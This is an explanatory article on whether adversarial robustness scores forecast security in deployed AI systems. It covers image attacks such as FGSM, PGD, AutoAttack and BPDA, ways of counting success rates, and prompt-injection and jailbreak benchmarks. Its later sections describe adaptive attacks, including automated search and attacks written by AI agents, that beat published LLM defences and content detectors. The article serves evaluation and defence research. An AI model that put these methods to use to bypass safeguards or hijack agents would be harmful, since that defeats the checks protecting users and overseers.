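# Whether adversarial robustness scores for AI models predict security in deployments that take untrusted input

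## What a robustness score measures and how it differs from accuracy

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Such attacks are older than modern neural networks. By 2004, spammers were adding innocuous words to their messages to get past filters that had learned which words mark spam. Malware scanners, image-moderation services and AI assistants that read web pages now face similar attacks. All of these systems take untrusted input, meaning any file, image, text or web page from someone who may want the system to fail.

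To measure robustness, researchers attack a model under fixed rules and record how often it still gets the right answer, as a percentage. A model that withstands 80% of attacks in the laboratory won't necessarily be harder to break in deployment than one that withstands 50%. That depends on the attack the testers used, the changes their rules allowed, what real attackers know, and the rest of the pipeline (the chain of preprocessing, models, rules, human review and final action that handles an input).

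### Deliberate changes, random noise and ordinary wear

In this field, a perturbation is a deliberate change to an input meant to alter the model's output. The best-known image example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They changed a photograph's pixel values by roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon" (labels as given in a 2019 survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*). The two pictures look the same to a person.

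Words cannot change by invisible amounts, so an attacker working on text swaps them for near-synonyms. In one film review from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), the attack replaced "quite honestly" with "utterly frankly" and "probably" with "presumably". A sentiment classifier rated the original review positive with 78% confidence and the altered one negative with 59.9% confidence, though a reader would take the same opinion from both. Other swaps arguably change the meaning enough to justify a different rating. For example, one of the automatic methods compared in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) replaced "powerful" with "short" in a film review.

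Such small changes can matter because their effects add up across the many numbers in an image. Goodfellow and colleagues start with the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. Let the input have *n* numbers, let *m* be the average size of a weight, and let the attacker change each number by at most ε. If the attacker raises every number that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every number that has a negative weight by ε, the total rises by ε*mn*. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel, so when the weights are of similar size, noise typically moves the total by only about ε*m*√*n*. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, *n* is 150,528, so noise moves the total about 388 times less than the attack does.

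The three researchers argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. They used this idea to build the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that changes the input in one step, in the direction that most increases the model's error. The weakness persists in current commercial systems. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports success rates of up to 97% for visually subtle changes to images shown to GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

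Ordinary inputs can also be flawed, as when photographs are blurred or badly compressed, or people mistype. The software tool *perturber* (2026) introduces everyday mistakes into text, such as typos, dropped punctuation, changed capitals and a space inside a word. Its documentation lists twelve cases in which such an edit turned a model's right answer into a wrong one. Natural corruption can therefore cause errors without anyone searching for the most harmful change, as an attacker would.

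Robustness to random corruption carries over poorly to adversarial attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, which they attacked with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A network with no special training misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Two networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack's changes did about as badly, misclassifying 86.2% and 90.4%. A network trained on attacked images misclassified 17.9%.

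Random testing can also miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so the system will almost certainly pass them all. An attacker searches for failures instead of drawing inputs at random, and may find one in an afternoon. Careful evaluations therefore test attacks separately from other inputs. For instance, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same image classifiers separately against attacks, Gaussian noise and natural corruption.

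### The two formulas

Accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered test inputs that a model handles correctly:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of test inputs, *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th input, *y*ᵢ is its correct label, and *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the label the model gives it. The bold **1** equals 1 when the statement in its brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The sum is the number of correct answers, and dividing it by *N* gives the share of inputs the model labels correctly.

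Robust accuracy adds an opponent:

$$\text{Robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

Here δ is a perturbation, *x*ᵢ + δ is the altered input, and Δ is the perturbation limit, the set of all changes the test permits. The minimum takes the worst case over Δ, so an input scores 1 if the model is right for every permitted change and 0 otherwise. Δ normally includes leaving the input unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy.

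For images, the usual limit is that no pixel value may change by more than some ε. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, set ε to 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness, which is the most common setting for small colour images. One of their networks had an accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0%, so high accuracy does not imply robustness. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Habibi and colleagues increased one dimension of their network's internal units from two to four, accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell sharply.

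Robust accuracy is only partly a worst-case measure, though people often describe it as one. It takes the worst change to each input but then averages over inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) argues that a figure of 90% robust accuracy gives a reader no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. This matters in deployment because an attacker can often choose which picture or file to start from and has no reason to choose an average one.

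### Two classifiers, two orderings

Suppose testers run two image classifiers on the same 1,000 images. Classifier A gets 950 right, and an attack then changes 380 of those answers to wrong ones. Classifier B gets 920 right, and the same attack under the same limit changes 92 of its correct answers.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 950 | 920 |
| Flipped by the attack | 380 | 92 |
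| Still right afterwards | 570 | 828 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 92% |
| Robust accuracy | 57% | 82.8% |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 10% |

By accuracy A comes first, and by robust accuracy B does, with a much wider margin. The last row uses the definition in Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*: flipped inputs divided by the inputs the model had right to begin with, here 380/950 and 92/920. With that definition the three quantities fit together exactly:

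$$\text{Robust accuracy} = \text{Accuracy}\times(1-\text{Attack success rate})$$

For A this gives 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, and for B 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.828.

Which classifier is better depends on how much of the traffic is hostile. Let *q* be the share of incoming images that come from attackers as capable as the one in the test. Then A handles a share 0.95 − 0.38*q* of all images correctly and B handles 0.92 − 0.092*q*. The two shares are equal when *q* is about 10.4%. Below that, A makes fewer mistakes overall, even though it is far easier to attack. This comparison counts all mistakes as equally harmful, which they rarely are. A missed piece of malware can do more harm than many mislabelled photographs, and when successful attacks are that harmful, B may be the better choice at a much lower *q*. Carlini and colleagues note that where attacks are very unlikely and their consequences mild, robustness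 may not justify any loss of ordinary accuracy.

### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

The formula for robust accuracy asks for the worst of all permitted changes. Nobody can try them all. Even a small image allows an astronomical number of combinations, so testers run an attack algorithm and record whether it finds a change that works. If it finds one, the input has failed for certain. If it finds none, the input may be safe, or the attack may have missed something. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, since a stronger attack that nobody has yet invented could lower it. They say this of their own results, which rest on AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks. (Certified robustness works from the other side, with a mathematical guarantee that sets a floor.)

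A teaching experiment shows how loose the bound can be. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then attacked it with FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD) at the same perturbation limits. FGSM took a single step, while PGD took twenty small ones and pulled the image back inside the limit whenever a step went too far.

| Largest change per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in percentage points |
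|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% | none |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 |

At a limit of 0.15, a tester using only FGSM would have reported 60.20%, although the network's true robust accuracy was at most 32.47%. The PGD figure varied only from 32.36% to 32.54% over five random starts, so chance explains little of the gap. A robustness score can be consistent across runs and still be far too high if the attack is weak.

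*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) emphasises that a robust accuracy is one point on a curve, and the point depends on where the tester sets the limit. Within one column, the same network under the same attack scores 93.90% at one limit and 6.02% at another. Readers can learn almost nothing from a score reported without its limit and attack.

Upper bounds are also unreliable for comparing classifiers. Suppose a better attack flips another 300 of B's images and none of A's. B drops from 82.8% to 52.8%, below A's 57%, so the ranking reverses although neither classifier has changed. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) states the general result that a ranking by accuracy under attack need not match the ranking by true robustness.

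### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A robustness score depends on a threat model, the full set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. The limit Δ is one of these assumptions. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

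Robust accuracy counts every flipped answer equally, even if the defender cares about only some of them. In malware detection, Carlini and colleagues note, the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. A scanner could therefore score poorly because attacks easily make harmless files look malicious, which few criminals would try to do. It could also score well overall but poorly on malicious files altered to look benign.

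The basic division in attacker knowledge is between white-box and black-box access. A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters and so can compute which change to each pixel would do the most damage. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes a finer scale, with grey-box access in between and "no-box" for an attacker who has neither knowledge nor direct access. Most academic evaluations assume white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks. A model that truly withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box attackers under the same limit, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

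A white-box score can be wrong in either direction as a forecast of security. It makes the model look safer than it is if the tester's attack was weaker than the best one available, but it may understate the model's safety in a deployment where attackers have no access to the parameters. It is hard to tell the size of either error from the score alone.

### Successful attacks, divided by what?

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by a total, and publications use different totals. The 40% for classifier A came from dividing 380 successful attacks by the 950 images it had originally classified correctly. Dividing by all 1,000 images gives 38%. Carlini and colleagues mention that some papers do not require the model to have classified the original input correctly. If testers also count A's 50 original mistakes as successes, the rate across all 1,000 images becomes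 43%.

Those gaps are small, but larger ones appear when an attacker may try repeatedly, as is usual in tests of language models. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 40 scenarios. The success rate is 5% per attempt but 40% per scenario. The per-attempt rate suits a defender who locks accounts after one failure. If the attacker can keep trying, the per-scenario rate is the appropriate one.

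Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the arithmetic for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If *p* is 1% and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ninety attempts succeeds is about 60%, with no improvement in the attack itself. Real attempts are seldom independent, and an attacker who learns from failures can have a higher chance of success than the formula gives.

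Benchmarks for indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in content that a language model reads, meant to make it act against its user) mostly count scenarios. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) defines the attack resistance rate as the share of scenarios in which the attack failed, and the attack success rate as the remainder. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests each target model on 1,024 cases involving malicious web pages. It counts an attack as successful if any attempt reaches the attacker's goal, and reports first-attempt success separately. Reporting both is good practice because it shows how much of the success rate comes from repeated attempts.

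Without such detail, comparisons go wrong. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The researchers also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to the model Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a very high randomness setting, using no attack technique other than repetition. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

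The email challenge *LLMail-Inject* (2025) used a different unit, the team. It recorded whether a team of attackers eventually beat a defence and how many submissions the successful teams made before their first success. The average was 89 against a text classifier and 506 against a defence that used a language model as judge, with enormous variation between teams. Two defences beaten by the same number of teams may still differ a good deal in how many submissions it takes to beat them.

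The numerator is also hard to measure. Comparing labels shows whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded, but with a language model someone has to judge the text, and that judge is usually another program. Nguyen and colleagues scored an attack that translates requests into little-used languages. A check for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while a language model that read the answers for usable content counted 4 (2.7%). For one of the three models, they read the 50 final responses and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

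Errors of this kind weaken the upper-bound argument, which assumes that every recorded success is real. A judge that reports false successes can push measured robustness below the true value. Such errors can also make equally robust systems appear different. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected measurement is 46% for the system on which the judge misses more successes than it falsely reports, and 60% for the system on which it falsely reports more than it misses.

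### Three forecasts from one number

A test score's predictive validity is how well it forecasts results outside the test. A robustness score can be used to forecast three things: the level of risk in deployment, how models rank by that risk, and how raising the score would change it. A score that forecasts one of these well may be useless for another.

The most ambitious use of a robustness score is to predict the level of risk. Classifier B's attack success rate was 10%, so a buyer might expect one attack in ten to get through once B is in service. That would be true only if real attackers matched the test in skill, knowledge, number of attempts and the changes they make to inputs, and if the rest of the pipeline made no difference. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and found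 that these conditions often fail. Weaknesses were frequently in the program logic that combined the outputs of several models, which no test of a single model would reveal. The team also observed that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even with thorough knowledge of the system, so a pipeline that cuts off repeated bad inputs could be more secure than its models' scores imply.

A robustness score can rank models correctly even if it doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed. If real attackers succeeded half as often as the test's attack against every model, the predicted success rates would all be wrong, but the ranking would be right. That may be enough for someone choosing between two products. But the ranking can also change with the attack. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), a network trained to resist one family of small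 pixel changes looked the most robust when each network faced the kind of attack it had trained on. Under a very strong FGSM attack, it lost 72.1 percentage points of accuracy, not much better than the 85.6 points an undefended network lost, while a network trained on FGSM lost 32.6. Since changing the attack in the laboratory can change the ranking, moving from the laboratory to deployment can too.

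Even if robustness scores correctly rank products by how well they resist attacks in service, raising a product's score may not reduce the number of attacks that succeed. Companies whose models score well may also monitor their systems more closely, and the monitoring could be what keeps attackers out. In that case, if A's developer retrained it and raised its robust accuracy from 57% to 75%, the retraining would add no monitoring and might not prevent any attacks.

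Assessing the record up to 2020, Evtimov and colleagues wrote that defences of this type "have not substantially improved the security of ML systems in practice", because deployments often break the assumptions behind them. Their judgement is based on one company's systems and mainly concerns defences against small pixel changes, which few of the attackers they considered relevant could make or needed to make. A defence against a method that attackers do use might work better. It could reduce successful attacks on its own system even if the robustness score still ranked that system wrongly against a competitor's.

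## How the choice of attack sets the score

A weak attack inflates a robustness score by an amount that depends on details such as how many steps the attack took and whether anyone adapted it to the defence. These details seldom appear beside the published score.

### Projected gradient descent

Most robustness scores for image classifiers come from projected gradient descent (PGD) or a refinement of it. PGD needs white-box access. It works with the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss shows, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The attack then runs like this:

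1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the perturbation limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now further from its original value than the limit allows, pull it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the model gives a wrong label.

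*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) writes one round of the version without a random start as

$$x_{t+1}=\text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_t+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\right)\right)$$

Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* rounds, *y* is the correct label, *J* is the loss and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, and the clip function carries out step 4. In most of that study's experiments α was 0.15 times the limit ε. With a limit of 8 brightness steps, each round moves a pixel by 1.2. A pixel that starts at 100 and keeps rising reaches 107.2 after six rounds. The seventh would take it to 108.4, so the clip function sets it to 108. The pixel can come back down if the gradient later changes direction.

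The tester chooses the step size, the number of rounds, the number of random restarts and the loss, and a poor choice of any of these can ruin the test. For example, 20 rounds with a step size of 0.1 brightness levels could change a pixel by at most 2 levels, even if the limit is 8. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* used 20 rounds for white-box attacks when it measured how accuracy varies with the limit. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used between 100 and 10,000 rounds, continuing until the attack stopped improving.

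### Defences that hide the gradient

More rounds don't help if the gradient doesn't show how to change the image. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. A tiny change to a pixel almost always rounds to the same value, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged. Even after 10,000 rounds, the tester would report that the attack had failed on every image. But a change of 8 brightness steps, which the usual limit permits, pushes about half of all pixels over a rounding boundary and changes their rounded values by 16. The classifier may therefore be as easy to fool as it was without the rounding.

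Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients and describe three ways it arises, each with a way around it:

- A step such as rounding gives a gradient that is zero or wrong. The attacker keeps the step when computing the model's answer but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a step that barely changes the image, it is enough to pretend the step isn't there. The technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).
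- Random changes to the input or the network make each gradient noisy. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- A long chain of repeated computation, such as a loop that cleans the image before classification, makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

They tried these techniques on nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The defenders had claimed white-box robustness for all nine, without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The three researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, staying within the limits the defenders had set. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, and to 55% for the seventh.

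The other two defences used adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training and teaching it to classify the attacked images correctly. The better one kept 47% accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now lists that method at 44.04%, so years of stronger attacks have lowered its score by only about three points. A score can therefore hold up under later attacks if the defence leaves the attacker a usable gradient and the testers search hard for attacks that work.

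Testers can often spot a hidden gradient from results that should be impossible. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, as it did in the handwritten-digit experiment of Hummel and colleagues. White-box attacks should beat black-box ones, and random guessing shouldn't find failures that a gradient attack missed. Raising the limit on how much the attacker can change the picture should raise the success rate, and with no limit the attack should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the picture entirely. Athalye and colleagues warn that these checks may not catch every case.

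The problem has continued since 2018. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews 2025 research that found it in defences that use an image generator to clean the input and, under particular training settings, in a popular form of adversarial training.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench ranking

AutoAttack is an attempt to take these choices away from the tester. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, with no settings to tune, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe:

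1. The first is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It maximises cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers.
2. The second is the same attack with a different loss. When a network's scores for the various labels are very large, cross-entropy can become almost flat and its gradient almost zero. The second loss is a ratio that stays the same if all the scores grow by the same factor.
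3. The third, called FAB, picks a wrong label and looks for the smallest change that produces it.
4. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box search that uses no gradients, so hiding them doesn't stop it.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. In their documentation, Croce and colleagues show a shortened version run on 50 images and a network from 2019, which classified 46 of the images correctly before any attack. Ordinary PGD left 29 correct, a score of 58%. AutoAttack's first attack broke 19 of the 46 and its second broke one more, which left 26 correct, a score of 52%. Fifty images are too few for a reliable score, and the network's leaderboard figure is 59.53%. According to Talluri, AutoAttack's developers tested over 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than originally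 published for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank image classifiers. Its maintainers run the attack on submitted models themselves, with full white-box access. If someone finds a stronger attack on a particular model, the leaderboard shows the lower figure beside the AutoAttack result and ranks the model by it. These were the leading entries in spring 2026, when the newest networks on the main list, for the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, still dated from 2024:

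| Image set | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy of the leader | Robust accuracy of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes, small images) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes, small images) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes, larger images) | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Even the best CIFAR-10 network on the list fails on about a quarter of images under changes that people barely notice. The three networks at the bottom come from papers that proposed defences. They correctly classify more than 89% of unaltered images but less than 0.3% of images under attack.

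The ranking excludes three kinds of model: those whose gradients are mostly zero, those that behave randomly, and those that run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues exclude these models, which correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient, because no standard attack tests them reliably. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but they cover fewer systems. A deployed system that compresses or rounds images before classifying them would not qualify as a whole, so a buyer can look up a score only for the network inside it.

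Even within these rules AutoAttack can miss a good deal. MeanSparse is an add-on that suppresses small variations in the internal signals of an already trained network. RobustBench lists it on both sets of small images, together with the results of an attack adapted to it using BPDA, the technique from 2018:

| Network | AutoAttack score without MeanSparse | AutoAttack score with MeanSparse | Score with MeanSparse under the adapted attack |
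|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The add-on raised every network's AutoAttack score by one to two points, which would have put it first on both lists. Under the adapted attack, each network scored lower than it had without the add-on. So a difference of a point or two near the top of the leaderboard is a weak reason to choose one network over another, at least if nobody has tried an adapted attack. Some corrections are larger. One network built around a differential equation scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% when the testers added attack images made on the network it was derived from.

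### The same attack in two software libraries

Two implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength, so naming the attack is still not enough. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report results from AttackBench, a framework for testing attacks instead of models. They ran 102 attacks on nine networks and gave each attack the same budget of model queries. For each network, they drew a curve of the lowest robust accuracy that any attack reached at each perturbation limit. An attack's "optimality" measures how close its own curve comes to this one, with 100% meaning a match.

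APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD that AutoAttack uses, was among the best attacks in the comparison. On CIFAR-10 it reached an optimality of 90.9% in the AdvLib library but only 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to small differences in the code, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They add that many libraries return the last altered image the attack produced, even if an earlier one was better. Some attacks crashed under certain conditions.

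The 91% and 26% figures measure optimality, not the share of images each version breaks. But they show that two laboratories could test the same network with "APGD at 8/255" and publish very different scores. RobustBench avoids this problem by running one implementation on every model. Readers can compare a score in a vendor's own report with another only if the report names the library and its settings.

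### Static and adaptive tests of language models

Gradients are much less useful against language models. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is nothing halfway between two words, and changing one word can alter the model's response unpredictably. The best-known gradient attack on text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise only 20 added tokens (words or pieces of words), based on figures in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Many developers therefore test their defences against a static attack set, a fixed list of texts that worked on an earlier model.

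Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks tuned against the particular defence. Some of the defences address jailbreaks and others prompt injection. All the attacks follow the same cycle: propose candidates, score them against the defended system, keep the best and use them to make the next proposals. The group ran this cycle in four ways:

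- Gradient attacks used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, against one defence only.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model wrote an attack, saw the defended system's response and a score, and tried again for up to five rounds. The researchers ran 32 such sessions for each test case and used the scores to train the attacking model.
- In search, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, guided by comments and scores from a second model.
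- In a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, people attacked AI agents in 40 challenges that covered various defences, models and tasks.

Each defence faced the one or two methods that the researchers expected to work best. These are the results of the automated attacks:

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | Above 95% |
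| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to block harmful requests | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injected instructions | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injected instructions | Search | 96% |
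| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Search | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

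The defences had scored well against static attacks. With the ready-made attacks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks such as handling email, the success rate against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching was as low as 1%. Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2% on AgentDojo in July 2025. About three months later, in October, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported 96% on the same benchmark using the adaptive search.

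The human attackers beat every challenge in the competition. On a subset of scenarios and defences that the search attack also tried, search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so this compares one program with the combined efforts of a crowd, and a typical participant may have done worse than the program. The result still differs from image research, where simple programs find attacks far better than people do. In another competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 464 participants made over 272,000 attempts and hijacked each of the 13 models at least once (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

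Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand, so false successes from an automated judge are an unlikely explanation for these results. But a 96% success rate in their tests doesn't mean that 96% of attacks in deployment would work. They assumed attackers with a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. The search attack on the detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, and the competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran. Few outsiders attacking a company's email assistant would see either. Knowing how a defence worked also helped attackers, raising their success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%.

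The table also cannot be used to rank the defences. The researchers followed each defence's original test procedure, so the tasks and the definition of success vary, and they warn against comparing the figures. PIGuard's 71% may mean it is harder to beat than the other three detectors, which were tested on the same benchmark with the same kind of attack. But the figure cannot be used to compare PIGuard with Circuit Breakers, which was tested on a different problem with a different attack.

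Later tests suggest that some defences do withstand adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection. Five of them had kept the success rate of static attacks close to zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Adaptive attacks raised that rate again for four of the five, but not for Progent. Some other defences built into the system around the model also gave real protection. Progent and the four that failed had looked about equally good on static scores, so those scores did not show which of the five would withstand adaptive attacks.

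*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) found a smaller effect. Its attacker was a language model that read the defender's earlier replies and changed its approach, while the defending model started afresh each round. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 7.9–16.8% when the attacker had 15 rounds. Repetition alone may account for some of that rise, since a fixed 1% chance per round gives a 14% chance over 15 independent rounds. The choice of attacking model also mattered. Pooling the results of three attacking models produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best single model, although this took three times as many attempts.

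### AI agents that write attacks

Adapting an attack used to take an expert, which is one reason so many developers relied on fixed lists. AI agents can now do part of that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the description and code of a defence for image classifiers and asked them for images that would defeat it. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 37% of those in real research code.

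The exercises are 24 clean, simple versions of published defences from a self-study course. The real set contains 51 implementations. Carlini and colleagues started with 211 papers that had public code, but could get the defences from only 46 of them to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and the later Claude Opus 4 broke 79%, but Sonnet broke only 13% of the real defences, while Opus 4 broke 30%. An attacker's results on simple exercises are therefore a poor guide to how well it can attack real code.

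The 63% of defences that survived were not necessarily robust. Research code is often messy and poorly documented, and an agent can fail because it can't work out how to run or modify the program. The successes also need careful interpretation, because other researchers had already published attacks on some of these defences, and the benchmark may run others with worse settings than their developers would have chosen.

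In *AutoAdvExBench* the agents attacked one defence at a time, whereas *Claudini* (2026) had agents design general attack programs. An agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, received a library of more than 30 existing attacks with their results. Over about 100 experiments, it repeatedly proposed a new method, wrote the code, tested it and used the outcome to plan the next attempt. It developed these methods on three small, unrelated models by trying to make them output random strings of tokens. The best method then made the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign output a fixed word in all 50 test cases. The best earlier automated attack, with automatically tuned settings, succeeded in 82%.

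A separate run targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content, and raised the attack success rate on 40 test requests from 47.5% with the best existing method to 80%. These attacks need white-box access, so they apply most directly to models whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known methods, and the agents did much worse without the library. But a defence that withstood earlier attacks can still fail against a better combination of the same methods, and finding one no longer takes a specialist's time. *Claudini* concludes that this kind of automated search should be the minimum test for any new defence.

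The date of a score therefore matters. A robust accuracy measured in 2024 with that year's best attacks remains a correct record of the test, but using it as a forecast assumes that attackers have learned nothing since. That assumption weakens faster as attacks become easier to develop. The leading CIFAR-10 scores have held up well, perhaps because many people had already spent years attacking adversarially trained image networks. The defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had not been through years of such attacks.

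### Uses of a static test

Static tests have practical advantages over adaptive ones. RobustBench points out that adaptive evaluation takes a lot of time and can't be standardised, since the attack has to change with the defence. It argues that a standard attack estimates robustness accurately in most cases, provided the models meet its restrictions, and it treats adaptive results as a complement. That argument is more convincing for small changes to images, where the standard attack is already a strong search, than for a fixed list of texts, which involves no search.

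A fixed list of attacks is still good for catching regressions, which are updates that make security worse. Suppose a company runs the same 500 attacks against its assistant before and after every update. If the number that succeed rises from 5 to 60, the update has probably broken something, and the company can find this out within hours and at little cost. This check doesn't depend on assumptions about how skilled attackers are. A drop from 60 to 5 is harder to interpret, because the new version may be more secure or its developers may have trained it on similar attacks.

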